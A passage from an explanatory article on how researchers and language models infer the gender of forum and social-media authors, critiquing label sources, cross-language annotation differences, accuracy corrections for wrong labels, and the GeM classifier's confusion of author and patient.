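| "my girlfriend" | man | 2.7 | 92% | 54% |

The gender split on real forums can be even more uneven. Flesch and Burnett (2025), in *Mesurer les inégalités de genre en ligne avec le genre grammatical*, studied r/france, the largest French-language forum on Reddit, and found that about 13 percent of the users whose gender they could determine were women. If the Twitter ratio held there, a user who wrote the French equivalent of "my husband" would have only a 66 percent chance of being a woman.

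DailyStrength, the site that Shrestha and colleagues used, has the opposite imbalance, with about 83 percent women. By the same calculation, someone there who writes "my wife" has a 58 percent chance of being a man, yet their program would label every such person "man". The true chance is probably higher, because adding the family terms slightly raised the program's overall accuracy. That would be surprising if one of the main terms were wrong two times in five.

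A likelihood ratio from one site may not fit another. The calculation assumes that women and men on the forum mention their partners in the same proportions as Twitter users did in 2010, but a support group for people with a particular illness could easily differ. Researchers who know the gender of even a few hundred members could count the phrases on their own forum instead. When the author is posting about a husband's illness, correctly guessing the author's gender doesn't help a researcher who needs the patient's.

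### A rule against guessing from partners

Duolingo, the language-learning company, has to decide which of its cartoon characters can speak each practice sentence. A male character shouldn't say "I am her daughter", for example. The company's language experts had labeled about 195,000 short texts for this purpose, but inconsistently. In *WhoSaidIt*, Gao, Monroe and colleagues (2026) describe writing stricter rules and relabeling some of the texts. The labels cover nine attributes of the speaker, including "male", "female", "parent" and "vegetarian".

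The original instructions defined "male" as a speaker who "self-identifies as male", but annotators could disagree about whether mentioning a wife counted as self-identifying. Under the new rules, they may not infer a speaker's gender from a partner unless the text or its context explicitly supports the inference. The Russian sentence for "My wife is smart" therefore gets the label "adult" and no gender.

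To write the rules, Gao and colleagues first had OpenAI's GPT-4o look for patterns in up to 50 positive and 50 negative examples of each label in each language. Human experts then turned its suggestions into a single set of instructions. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet applied an early version of these instructions to a larger sample. Of the texts it labeled "male", 94.5 percent had been given the same label by the earlier annotators. But it found only 55.9 percent of the texts that those annotators had labeled "male" and 45.6 percent of those they had labeled "female".

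Gao and colleagues attribute this gap mainly to whether a mention of a partner counted as evidence of gender. If they are right, a large share of the old gender labels rested only on a mention of a husband, wife or similar. Language experts with time to think assigned those labels, so people as well as software guess gender from partners.

People then relabeled 3,000 texts for gender in eleven languages, with one main annotator per language and a senior expert checking some of the work. The table gives the agreement between old and new labels, measured by kappa:

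| Language | "Male" | "Female" |
|---|---|---|
| Italian | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Japanese | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| French | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Portuguese | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Korean | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Turkish | 0.23 | 0.15 |
| Russian | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Spanish | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| German | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Chinese | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| English | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The low figures look worse than they are because Gao and colleagues deliberately chose about twice as many texts on which the model and the old labels disagreed as texts on which they agreed. An English kappa of 0.03 on this selection doesn't mean that the old English labels were useless across the whole collection.

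The differences between languages are harder to explain. Grammar can't be the whole reason, because Spanish and Portuguese mark gender on adjectives much as Italian does, yet their figures are far lower. Japanese has no such endings and is near the top. Gao and colleagues attribute the contrast to differences in how annotators inferred gender. Presumably the Japanese and Italian annotators had already been following something close to the stricter rule, while the English ones had not. Anyone who combines human labels from several languages could easily mistake such a difference in annotators' habits for a difference between the speakers.

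Gao and colleagues then tested four language models against the new labels. Each model did the task twice, once with the detailed rules in its prompt and once with only the short definition and an example. These are the F1 scores:

| Model | "Male", with rules | "Male", without | "Female", with rules | "Female", without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.83 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.56 |
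| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Every score rose by between 0.06 and 0.30 when the prompt included the rules. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the lowest score for "male" without the rules and came within 0.02 of the best with them. Only 124 of the 3,000 texts had the label "female", and Gao and colleagues divided those between development and testing, so a few texts can noticeably change a score. They also used Claude's disagreements to choose the texts, which makes Claude's results hard to compare with those of the other models.

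Models repeatedly relied too much on individual words, sometimes answering "female" because a sentence contained a gendered noun that referred to somebody else. In the disagreements that Gao and colleagues inspected, Gemini and DeepSeek were more likely to make such mistakes, including guessing the writer's gender from a mention of a partner, while Claude and GPT-4.1 more often followed the rules.

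All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably follow the rules more closely. But a more capable model given only the short definition would still have to decide whether "my wife" counts as self-identification, and that is a choice for whoever writes the prompt. English illustrates this well. It had the worst agreement between old and new labels, yet GPT-4.1 with the final rules reached an F1 of 1.00 for "male" and 0.88 for "female" on the English texts that Duolingo has released. (There were few of them, with only 96 "male" texts across five languages.)

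The texts in *WhoSaidIt* are fictional, so "My wife is smart" has no real author whose gender could be checked. The scores measure how well a model follows a rule about evidence, not how often mentions of a partner correctly indicate a real person's gender. Gao and colleagues warn against using models trained on this data to infer real people's attributes without testing in each language and human review of unclear cases. In a health study, the same rule would prevent errors about people in same-sex couples, but it would also discard "my husband" on forums where the phrase correctly indicates the writer's gender 97 percent of the time.

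### When grammar gives the answer

*WhoSaidIt* includes the French example "Je suis végétarienne, comme ma mère" ("I'm a vegetarian, like my mother"), labelled "female" and "vegetarian". The label "female" comes from the ending "-ienne", not from the mention of a mother, since a man would write "végétarien". The English translation gives the same information about diet and family but doesn't show the speaker's gender.

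*Grammatical gender* is a system in which words change form to match the gender of a noun or person. In many languages, it affects how people write about themselves. "I am old" in Spanish is "soy viejo" for a man and "soy vieja" for a woman, and "I went" in Italian is "sono andato" or "sono andata". Someone who posts on a French forum about falling on the stairs would write "je suis tombé" or "je suis tombée", revealing a gender that the English "I fell" does not.

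Grammar can correct a wrong guess based on the mention of a partner. "Je suis inquiet pour mon mari" means "I'm worried about my husband". A program that relies on the mention of a husband would guess that the writer is a woman, but "inquiet" is the masculine form, and a woman would normally write "inquiète". "Mon" doesn't show the writer's gender, because French possessives agree with the noun that follows, not with the owner.

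Ciot, Sonderegger and Ruths (2013) built a classifier that infers the gender of French Twitter users from the words after "je suis" ("I am"). Its average accuracy was 90 percent for the users it could classify, better than standard methods achieved on either French or English.

For r/france, Flesch and Burnett built a more elaborate version. It finds forms of "je suis" in various tenses, looks up the adjective, participle or noun that follows, and counts the masculine and feminine forms for each user. It assigns the gender with more forms, or "unknown" if there is a tie. They tested it on Reddit users who had stated their gender in a tag such as "F23". It was right for 56 of the 59 people it classified as women and 93 of the 96 it classified as men. It found about 75 percent of each group.

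Coverage was far lower on r/france, where the program could classify only 21.75 percent of 216,558 authors. The classified authors had written about 94 percent of the posts and comments, because people who write a lot eventually use a gendered form. Their median was 25 posts or comments, compared with two for authors the program could not classify. A health forum where most people ask one question and leave would give such a program much less text from each author. Common adjectives such as "triste" (sad) and "allergique" (allergic) have the same form for men and women, so "je suis allergique" does not reveal the writer's gender.

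Slavic languages reveal gender more often. In Slovene, "I worked" is "sem delal" for a man and "sem delala" for a woman, and the future and conditional have similar endings. *Gender Profiling for Slovene Twitter Communication* (Verhoeven, Škrjanec and Pollak, 2017) measured how much these endings help by training a classifier on 200 tweets from each of 3,490 users, first with the original words and then with dictionary forms, which lack most of the endings. Accuracy was 92.6 percent with the original words and 87.9 percent with the dictionary forms, while always guessing "man" would have scored 68.5 percent.

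The gain of about 5 points may seem small, given that the endings more or less reveal the writer's gender, but with 200 tweets per person the classifier already had plenty of other clues, such as topics and emoticons. In a single short post, one verb ending could easily be the only clue.

Even so, a gendered ending doesn't always show the author's gender. Here too, an author may be quoting someone else's "je suis". Some endings are also silent, so "désolé" and "désolée" (sorry) sound identical, and Flesch and Burnett found women who wrote masculine forms and some men who wrote feminine ones. When they checked 236 profiles from r/france by hand, they found three errors. One involved a man who had written "je suis fière" (I'm proud), with the feminine ending. The other two involved nonbinary people whom the program had classified as men.

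Nonbinary authors have few easy ways to avoid marking gender in French, because a past participle after "je suis" has to take some written ending. Flesch and Burnett (2025), in *Characterizing Non-binary French*, examined 137 authors who had explicitly described themselves as nonbinary. Only 24 ever used a form that combines the masculine and feminine endings, such as "content.e" (happy). Among the 21 who had used at least ten classifiable forms, four used only masculine ones. A program that reads every ending correctly will still label those four as men.

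## How accurate is the inference, and accurate against what?

Given enough text, language models can correctly guess the gender of more than 90 percent of real Reddit users. *GraphProfiler* reports 93.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was given an average of about 450 comments per person. Scores are usually lower with less text or other kinds of label, and a few are hardly better than a coin toss. Each score measures agreement with labels, so when a label is wrong, a guess counts as correct only if it repeats the mistake.

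### Where the labels come from

The easiest label to collect is a *profile statement*. The DailyStrength study took its labels from profile pages. PANDORA, the collection of real Reddit histories used in *GraphProfiler*, takes its labels from *flair*, a short tag that some Reddit forums let users display beside their names. Users can pick flair as a joke or forget to update it, so the researchers kept only people whose flair stayed the same each time it was recorded.

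*Self-disclosure patterns* find statements users make about themselves in their posts. Cinus, Monti and colleagues (2025), in *On the Inference of Sociodemographics on Reddit*, searched posts and comments from 2016 to 2020 for tags such as "F27" next to a word such as "I" or "my". They obtained a gender for about 403,000 users after dropping the roughly 4 percent who had contradicted themselves. An older dataset, RedDust, used similar patterns to label more than 300,000 Reddit users with traits including age and gender, as Tsaprazlis, Yi and colleagues (2026) describe in *SPARC*. A pattern can still match a tag that describes someone else, as in "my 27F girlfriend". The check for contradictions catches this mistake only if the user gives a different tag elsewhere.

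Inferring gender from *first names* doesn't require users to state it, but many names don't indicate a gender. O'Connor and colleagues cite an estimate that 52 percent of Twitter users can't be classified by name. Some names are unisex, and a list built from one country's names can mislabel people from another. Name matching can also assign a gender to a business account, such as PAUL_BAKERY.

Name-based labels are especially misleading if the program being tested is also given the names, because then the test mostly measures whether its guesses match a list of names. Current models rely on names. In *Demographic Inference from Social Media Data with Multimodal Foundation Models*, GPT models identified the gender of 263 X users with 94 percent accuracy from their usernames and display names alone. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) found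 that models were about as accurate on suspended Twitter accounts as on active ones, and concluded that the models inferred gender mainly from names.

Researchers also use *the forum where someone posts*. In one popular method, they choose a few Reddit forums as typically male or female, place thousands of others on a scale between them based on shared users, and score each user by where they comment. Cinus and colleagues object that the starting forums were chosen arbitrarily and never rigorously tested. When they instead trained a simple statistical model on users' statements of their own gender, it separated women from men 19 percent better on a standard measure. Forum labels seem particularly risky for health posts, because a man who asks a pregnancy forum about his wife's bleeding would probably be labeled a woman.

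*Human annotators* judge gender by looking at a profile or reading the posts. One study in O'Connor and colleagues' review checked crowd workers' judgments against sources such as LinkedIn pages, electoral rolls and personal websites. The workers were right about gender for 86.4 percent of accounts, and for 93.9 percent of those with a usable picture. An annotator who sees only a post about back pain has much less evidence.

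O'Connor and colleagues consider asking users directly the most reliable way to learn their gender, for example in a survey that also asks for their account names. One study they reviewed tested an existing program against such answers and found an F1 of 0.87 for women and 0.77 for men. But surveys reach only people who agree to take part, and some of them misreport their gender. Nonbinary respondents can't answer correctly if the form offers only "male" and "female".

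### People who state their gender are a selected group

When gender labels come from tags like "34F", the test includes only people who wrote such a tag. These people thought their gender was relevant and were willing to state it, so they may also write more openly about their bodies or partners. Researchers can delete the tags before testing, and *GraphProfiler* removed comments that directly disclosed age or sex, but the remaining text still comes from people who chose to state their gender.

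Accuracy could be much higher on posts that state the author's gender than on all posts. On the Reddit forum where users judge each other's behavior, a pattern search found tags giving the author's age and gender in 15.6 percent of posts. Suppose a program is right for 94 percent of tagged posts but only 75 percent of the others (both invented figures). Its accuracy over the whole forum would be 0.156 × 94 + 0.844 × 75, or about 78 percent, but a researcher whose labels all come from tags would measure 94 percent.

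Coverage may not carry over either. The French program could classify 75 percent of users with gender tags, but fewer than 22 percent of all authors on r/france.

O'Connor and colleagues add that whether people state their gender may vary with age, occupation, culture and social class. A test set made of self-disclosures can therefore represent women and men poorly even if it contains equal numbers of each.

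### Seventy-four studies and a contest

The 74 Twitter studies that O'Connor and colleagues reviewed report accuracies for gender from 51 to 97 percent and F1 scores from 0.58 to 0.96. Of the 44 studies that built their own method for gender, 25 used features chosen by hand, with best F1 scores from 0.58 to 0.93, and 15 used neural networks, with best F1 scores from 0.80 to 0.96.

O'Connor and colleagues warn against comparing these figures, because the studies used different test data and different measures. Some of the apparent progress may come from testing neural networks on famous or talkative users, who may be easier to classify than the random samples used to test older programs. The tests are also hard to repeat, because only two of the 24 studies that made their own labeled data provided a working link to the whole collection. Four studies that looked up users' names in a dictionary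 reported no accuracy figures.

A contest can make results comparable by giving every team the same data. PAN, a series of workshops on text analysis, has included contests in guessing authors' age and gender since 2013. The contests began with English and Spanish social media, added blogs, tweets and hotel reviews in 2014, and added Italian and Dutch in 2015. Nine of the studies in the Twitter review used PAN data.

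The 2016 contest tested whether a program trained on one kind of writing works on another. *Overview of the 4th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2016* (Rangel, Rosso and colleagues, 2016) describes how the organizers labeled the English and Spanish training data. They started from public LinkedIn profiles that listed a Twitter account. Two annotators independently judged each person's gender from their photograph and name, and a third settled disagreements. The organizers discarded unclear cases and kept equal numbers of women and men, with up to 1,000 tweets per author.

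The teams trained their programs on these tweets. In a preliminary round, the organizers tested the programs on posts from other social media by 348 English-speaking authors, again half women and half men. The best program identified gender with 55.75 percent accuracy. Random guesses happened to be right 54.02 percent of the time, and only two of the 17 programs did better. The best result in Spanish was 70.31 percent, but that test had only 64 authors.

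These programs are a decade old, and current language models don't need to be trained on tweets first. The result is still a reason for caution when health researchers apply a classifier built on Twitter to a patient forum, where posts are longer and cover different topics. Even within Reddit, *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that the performance of simple classifiers varied from one forum to another. Testing a classifier on a few hundred labeled posts from the forum under study would be a better guide to its accuracy there than a high score from somewhere else.

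### What language models achieve

In September 2026, *GraphProfiler* compared three ways of using GPT-4o to infer sex from the comments of 208 PANDORA users. Putting a user's whole comment history into one prompt worked best, at 93.8 percent. The paper's own system scored 88.5 percent. It first turns the comments into a network of linked facts, so that someone can trace each guess back to particular comments. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so newer models might well do better.

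Real posting histories are hard to share without exposing the people who wrote them, so Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues created SynthPAI, a collection of 7,823 comments by invented Reddit users (*A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, 2024). They used GPT-4 to write 300 personal profiles, then had language models adopt them and discuss topics with each other. They told the models to let the profiles influence what they wrote without stating the contents outright. People asked to tell the comments from real ones were right 51.9 percent of the time.

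GPT-4 inferred sex with 92.8 percent accuracy from an average of 26 short comments per author. It reached roughly 98 percent on the real profiles in Staab and colleagues' privacy study, apparently because real people sometimes state their sex plainly.

However, the choice of labels makes SynthPAI an easier test than it sounds. A human reader guessed each author's attributes from the comments, and Yukhymenko and colleagues kept a label only if the guess matched the profile. This left 1,110 of a possible 2,400 labels (eight attributes for each of 300 invented people). If a woman's comments gave no clue to her sex, or a misleading one, she isn't in the test for sex. The 92.8 percent therefore applies to authors whose sex a careful person could work out.

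*Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) used gender labels that didn't depend on what people wrote. The researchers recruited 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan who donated their complete ChatGPT histories, and took each person's gender from the records of the platform used for the donation. After removing messages in which people described their own demographics, they used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, to infer gender.

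| Model | Text per author | Source of labels | Score for gender |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole history in one prompt | about 450 real Reddit comments | flair | 93.8% accuracy |
| GPT-4o, network of linked facts | about 450 real Reddit comments | flair | 88.5% accuracy |
| GPT-4 | about 26 synthetic Reddit comments | invented profiles, where a human reader guessed correctly | 92.8% accuracy |
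| Llama 3.3 70B | a ChatGPT history | platform records | 0.76 weighted F1 |

*Weighted F1* is the average of the F1 scores for women and men, weighted by the number of people in each group. The lower score in the last row has several possible causes, which this comparison can't separate. The labels may be part of the reason, since these people hadn't chosen to display their gender on a forum. The model was also weaker, the donors came from countries that such models' training data probably covers less well, and people write differently to a chatbot than to other people.

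### Why one post is harder than many

Most comments say nothing about the writer's gender, so a program with a long history to read has more chances to find one that does. In *GraphProfiler*, the median prediction of sex relied on about 3 percent of a user's comments. Suppose each comment independently has a 3 percent chance of containing a usable clue. The chance of finding at least one clue in *n* comments is then

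1 − 0.97ⁿ

This gives 3 percent for one comment, 55 percent for 26, 95 percent for 100 and practically 100 percent for 450.

The real share of comments with clues is probably higher than 3 percent. *GraphProfiler* took 30 users whose age or sex its system had inferred correctly, deleted every comment the system had cited, and ran it again. The system was still right in 73.3 percent of cases, so other comments must have contained enough evidence. But when GPT-4o saw only a few comments chosen at random, it recovered age or sex in 7.5 percent of cases, compared with 51.9 percent when it saw the same number of cited comments. Guessing sex at random would have done better, so the model must usually have given no usable answer.

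In Zaman and Garimella's data, the model also needed a smaller share of men's messages to identify their gender. Among people whose gender it settled on correctly, the median share was 5 percent for men and 20 percent for women.

In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) asked six models to match three exam answers about happiness to the students who had written them by hand: a 17-year-old male, a 28-year-old female and a 45-year-old male. Each answer was a few dozen words long. Claude Fable 5 was right 94 percent of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 63 percent and Grok 4.5 35 percent, where chance is 33 percent. DeepSeek V4 attributed the boy's rather formal answer to the woman in 25 of 42 attempts. Lee chose texts that went against stereotype and combined age with gender, so these figures don't measure accuracy on gender alone, but they show how differently recent models can judge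 the same short text.

Tsaprazlis and colleagues used somewhat longer texts from podcast transcripts. They gave models about 200 words by one speaker and 20 utterances by another and asked whether the two speakers had the same sex. At the threshold where both kinds of error were equally common, GPT-5-mini was wrong 38 percent of the time and Llama 3.3 70B was wrong 42 percent of the time. Random guessing would be wrong 50 percent of the time.

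Inferring gender from a single health post can be much easier than inferring it from a person's whole posting history, or just as hard. "My period is ten days late" is strong evidence of the writer's gender, while three paragraphs about a sprained ankle may contain none. A program's accuracy on whole histories is therefore a poor predictor of its accuracy on a forum where most people post once.

### When some of the labels are wrong

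Suppose researchers test a program on 1,000 authors and it agrees with the label for 800 of them, but only 93 percent of the labels are right. (That is close to what the crowd workers achieved on accounts with a usable picture.) If there are only two possible answers, the program agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. Let *a* be the program's true accuracy, *r* the share of labels that are right and *m* the measured accuracy. If the program's errors are independent of the labels' errors, then

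*m* = *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*)

0.80 = 0.93*a* + 0.07(1 − *a*)

*a* = 0.73 / 0.86 ≈ 0.85

The program's true accuracy is about 85 percent, compared with a test score of about 80 percent. Even a perfect program would score only 93 percent on this test, because 7 percent of the labels are wrong and its correct answers there would count as errors.

The correction fails if the program has learned the errors in the labels. For example, the researchers might have labeled everyone who wrote "my husband" as a woman, and the 70 wrong labels might all belong to men with husbands. A program trained on these labels will learn the same rule and may call all 70 men women. If it does, the test counts those 70 errors as correct answers. The program is right about only 730 of the 1,000 authors, so its true accuracy is 73 percent rather than 85.

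If *s* is the share of wrong labels that the program repeats, the true accuracy is

*a* = *m* + (1 − *r*)(1 − 2*s*)

| Share of wrong labels the program repeats | Measured accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 87% |
| 15% (independent errors) | 80% | 85% |
| 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 100% | 80% | 73% |

Researchers can't find *s* from the test itself, because they don't know which labels are wrong. They need better labels for at least some authors, and the most obvious way to get them is to ask those authors. A larger test set with the same kind of label doesn't help, because it repeats the same errors.

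A language model can make the same mistakes as human annotators even if it was never trained on their labels. For instance, both may label the author of a post about a husband as a woman when he is a man. High agreement with annotators is therefore weaker evidence of accuracy than equally high agreement with the gender people report in a survey.

### Abstentions and gender balance

*GraphProfiler* also tested AutoProfiler, a system from *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) that divides the work among several cooperating copies of a model. AutoProfiler's accuracy for sex was 64.4 percent, or 134 of 208 users. That score counts as errors the 64 users for whom it didn't finish the task, most of whom had very long histories. The 134 correct answers are 93 percent of the 144 users it did finish. That is higher than the linked-facts system's 88.5 percent, but the linked-facts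 system answered for everyone, and the 144 may have been easier cases.

The 64 failures affect the score in the same way as deliberate abstentions would. The study that checked crowd workers against electoral rolls also tested Face++, a commercial program that infers gender from pictures. Face++ was right for 87.7 percent of accounts with a usable picture, but only 44.8 percent of all accounts. Two other studies in O'Connor and colleagues' review reported 94.4 and 88 percent for the same software. Readers can't tell which figure to expect without knowing how many accounts each study left out.

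A developer might make a model abstain when its stated confidence is low. AutoProfiler's accuracy on Reddit, for all attributes combined, rose from 85 percent at the lowest of five confidence levels to 100 percent at the top two. In Lee's test, however, five of the six models were no more accurate at higher confidence, and some were less accurate. Lee used only three texts, but the conflicting results are a good reason to check a model's confidence on labeled posts before using it to decide which answers to keep.

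The gender balance of the test set can change a score just as much. Zaman and Garimella's donors were 697 men and 360 women, so always answering "male" would have been right 66 percent of the time. The model's recall was 0.89 for men but only 0.50 for women, which gives an accuracy of about 76 percent. If recall stayed the same on other sites, accuracy would change with the share of women:

| Share of women | Model's accuracy | Accuracy of always guessing the larger group |
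|---|---|---|
| 34%, as among the donors | 76% | 66% |
| 50% | 70% | 50% |
| 83%, as on DailyStrength | 57% | 83% |

Recall would probably change, because women on a health forum write about different things than people asking ChatGPT for help with work. But a score from a mostly male group could be very misleading about a mostly female support group. In an extreme case, Llama-3-8B-Web, from the study of web-browsing models, never classified an account as female but could still score well on a mostly male site.

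## What goes wrong when a post is about someone else?

When a post describes someone other than its author, a program can identify one person's gender correctly but assign it to the other. If a woman writes about her father's stroke, the program may record her as a man or her father as a woman. How much this matters depends first on how often people write about someone else's health.

### How often health posts concern other people

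*Quality of Life Assessment of Diabetic patients from health-related blogs* studied Italian forums where relatives or friends wrote 25 to 30 percent of threads. The researchers identified threads by relatives from a phrase such as "my mother" or "my husband" in the first fifty words, because people tend to explain early on whom they are asking about. They report 93 percent accuracy for this rule. It would still misclassify someone who opens with "my mother has diabetes" and then asks about their own blood sugar.

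In these threads, the patient's gender is usually easier to find than the author's. There were about as many women as men among the patients, and about three quarters belonged to an older generation, such as parents and grandparents. But the researchers couldn't tell from the patient's gender whose feelings a thread expressed. If someone wrote fearfully about a mother's diabetes, the fear could have been the mother's or her child's.

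Two larger studies used conversations with chatbots, which are private and may cover different questions than forum posts do. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, analyzed 15,555 health conversations from people in four countries who had donated their ChatGPT histories. Between 46 and 64 percent of the conversations, depending on the country, concerned the user's own health. The rest were not all about other people, because they include conversations where it was unclear whose health was at issue. Women asked on behalf of a dependent far more often than men did, except in India:

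| Country | Women's health conversations about a dependent | Men's health conversations about a dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 11% | 1% |
| Pakistan | 9% | 4% |
| Brazil | 6% | 1% |
| India | 3% | 3% |

The donors were paid crowd workers, so these figures may not hold for each country as a whole. Most of the women who accounted for the gap were between 26 and 35, an age when many people have small children. If women on health forums also ask about others more often, a program that assumes every author is the patient will misidentify the patient more often in posts by women.

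The other chatbot study, *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Tolmachev and colleagues, 2026), uses a sample of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot. Of the conversations about symptoms or conditions, about 80 percent concerned the user and one in seven concerned someone else, such as a child, an aging parent or a partner. These categories leave out general questions about health, which probably explains much of the difference from the ChatGPT figures.

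The illness matters even more. *Did You Really Just Have a Heart Attack?* (Karisani and Agichtein, 2018) collected 7,192 tweets that named one of six conditions. Annotators recorded whether each tweet reported the poster's own illness, reported someone else's, discussed the condition in general or had nothing to do with health.

| Condition | Tweets about the author's illness | Tweets about someone else's illness | Someone else's share of the two |
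|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 1% | 17% | 94% |
| Cancer | 3% | 18% | 86% |
| Parkinson's disease | 2% | 9% | 82% |
| Stroke | 3% | 11% | 79% |
| Heart attack | 4% | 9% | 69% |
| Depression | 37% | 3% | 8% |

The last column is approximate because it comes from rounded percentages. "Someone else" includes strangers in the news, such as a designer with Parkinson's disease, as well as relatives. Even so, the difference between conditions is large. People with advanced Alzheimer's disease rarely tweet about it, but their children and grandchildren do. A program that assumes the person tweeting is the patient would be right for most personal tweets about depression and wrong for nearly all personal tweets about Alzheimer's.

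### A system that looks for the patient's gender

Lokala and colleagues built a system called GeM to find the patient's gender, because they wanted to study how women and men with heart disease describe mental health problems. Their data are about 16,000 Reddit posts and comments that mention heart disease, from forums on depression, anxiety, bipolar disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). GeM classifies each text by which of the four conditions it describes and whether the person with that condition is a man or a woman.

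GeM begins by *masking* certain words, which means replacing them with general markers. It uses a dictionary to replace gendered words, including pronouns such as "he" and "her", with markers written here as MAN and WOMAN. For example, "bachelor" becomes MAN and "bachelorette" becomes WOMAN. GeM also masks symptoms, so a phrase typical of anxiety becomes a marker for anxiety. Lokala and colleagues hoped this would stop the model from relying too heavily on particular words.

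The masked text then goes through two *encoders*, transformers that turn text into vectors. One is for symptoms and the other for gender. Both started as copies of RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, and Lokala and colleagues trained them further on posts and comments from Reddit. If *S* is the output of the symptom encoder and *G* the output of the gender encoder, GeM combines them as follows:

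*H* = *G* + softmax(*SG* / √768) *G*

The softmax turns the match between the two outputs into weights, and 768 is the length of each vector. The second term therefore mixes gender information, weighted by its connection to the symptoms. In principle, this should help GeM find the gender of the person with the symptoms rather than that of anyone else in the post. A final layer uses a single vector from the result to choose between "man" and "woman".

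These are the F1 scores for gender:

| Model | Posts | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, an older kind of neural network | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| BERT, an early transformer | 0.790 | 0.764 |
| RoBERTa | 0.786 | 0.800 |
| GeM | 0.801 | 0.801 |

GeM's F1 of about 0.80 is the highest for both posts and comments, but only by 0.011 for posts and 0.001 for comments. Lokala and colleagues also removed parts of GeM one at a time to measure what each contributed. They report those results only for symptoms, so it's unclear whether masking improved or worsened the guesses about gender.

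### Labels for a different person

Lokala and colleagues needed each patient's gender to train and test GeM as described, but they used labels from a program that guesses authors' gender.

The researchers trained a separate BERT classifier to tell men's posts from women's, using 72,000 posts from two general Reddit forums, r/AskMen and r/AskWomen. They found that men had written 92 percent of the posts on r/AskMen and women had written 94 percent of those on r/AskWomen. They then used the classifier's predictions as the gender labels for the heart disease posts.

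In the paper's own example, a man writes about a woman who is refusing a heart procedure, even though her cardiologist has warned her that she'll have a heart attack without it. Lokala and colleagues want GeM to find the woman's gender. But a classifier that correctly identifies the author's gender should label this post "man", and GeM's answer of "woman" would then be marked wrong. If the classifier instead labels the post "woman" because of all the uses of "she", the label is right for the patient only because the classifier was wrong about the author.

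When the author is the patient, the two targets are the same. This is probably the case for most posts in this collection, because people on forums about depression or anxiety mostly write about themselves. GeM's F1 may therefore be a poor measure of how well it works on posts about someone else.

Lokala and colleagues had people check the labels of 300 posts and comments, and report a best F-measure of 0.70 against the correct answers. The check covered both gender and symptoms, but the paper gives only one figure. If 0.70 applies to gender, GeM's score of 0.80 is suspiciously high, because even a perfect program would agree with such labels only about 70 percent of the time.

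GeM can therefore reach 80 percent only by repeating some of the labels' mistakes. The correction for wrong labels in the previous section shows how many. With a measured accuracy of 80 percent and 70 percent of the labels right, the true accuracy *a* depends on *s*, the share of wrong labels that the program repeats:

*a* = 0.80 + 0.30(1 − 2*s*) = 1.10 − 0.60*s*

At most 70 of GeM's 80 points of agreement can come from correct labels. At least 10 must therefore come from the 30 points of wrong labels, so *s* is at least one third. True accuracy could be anywhere from 50 percent, if GeM repeats all the wrong labels, to 90 percent, if it repeats a third of them. This treats F-measures as accuracies, which is reasonable for a rough estimate because the two genders are about equally common in the data. GeM learned from labels of this kind and has probably repeated many of their errors, so I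 would not read its F1 as evidence that it can find a patient's gender.

### Three posts and one error

Lokala and colleagues print three posts that show how GeM handles gender. The table counts the gendered nouns and pronouns in each:

| Post | Feminine words | Masculine words | Label | GeM's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A grandmother's heart attack | 3 | 3 | woman | woman |
| Panic attacks and menstrual hormones | 0 | 0 | woman | woman |
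| An IUD, a grandfather and depression | 0 | 7 | woman | man |

In the first post, the author's grandmother has had a heart attack brought on by stress after caring for a husband with dementia. Counting gendered words can't determine the patient's gender, because "grandma", "her" and "she" are balanced by "grandpa", "husband" and "his". BERT and GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, predicted "man", while RoBERTa and GeM predicted "woman". "Woman" is correct for the grandmother, but the post doesn't show the gender of the grandchild who wrote it.

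The writer of the second post used to take Prozac and still had panic attacks once or twice a month, which the writer links to "my menstrual hormones". Here the writer is the patient, and "my" shows that the hormones are the writer's own. GeM and GPT-2 classified the writer as a woman. BERT and RoBERTa classified the writer as a man, although the post contains no masculine words, so gendered words can't explain every error.

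The third post opens with the author's problems with an IUD (a contraceptive coil) since a first heart attack. It then describes how weak and unhappy the author's grandfather was after his own heart attack, and ends with the author's debt and depression. A human reader would probably conclude that the author has a uterus and that the grandfather is a separate patient, but GeM labelled the post "man".

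Lokala and colleagues conclude that posts about the author alone are easier to classify than posts that turn to others and then return to the author. This is plausible, but their error analysis gives a few examples and no count. The test set contained roughly 3,300 posts and comments, so GeM must have disagreed with the gender label several hundred times, and they show one of those cases. They don't report how many of the others switched between people, or how often GeM handled such a switch correctly. They also say that GeM correctly handles mentions such as "my mother" and "my brother", but neither phrase appears in the examples they cite.

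### Why the wrong person's gender wins

In English, the words that show whose health a post describes, such as "I", "me" and "my", often carry no gender. A noun like "grandfather" does, but it may refer to someone whose health isn't in question. A program trained to answer "man" or "woman" can easily learn to rely on the gendered noun and ignore the pronoun that identifies the patient. Gao and colleagues saw the same mistake in much newer models, which sometimes inferred a speaker's gender from a noun that referred to somebody else.

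Masking may make this worse, because it keeps the gender of a word but discards the difference between "grandfather", "brother" and "he". In the IUD post, all seven masculine words refer to one man, but masking turns them into seven identical markers. The model can still use the surrounding words, including "my", to recover some of what masking removed.

GeM must also give one answer for the whole post, even if the post describes several people. An invented example shows how much this leaves out:

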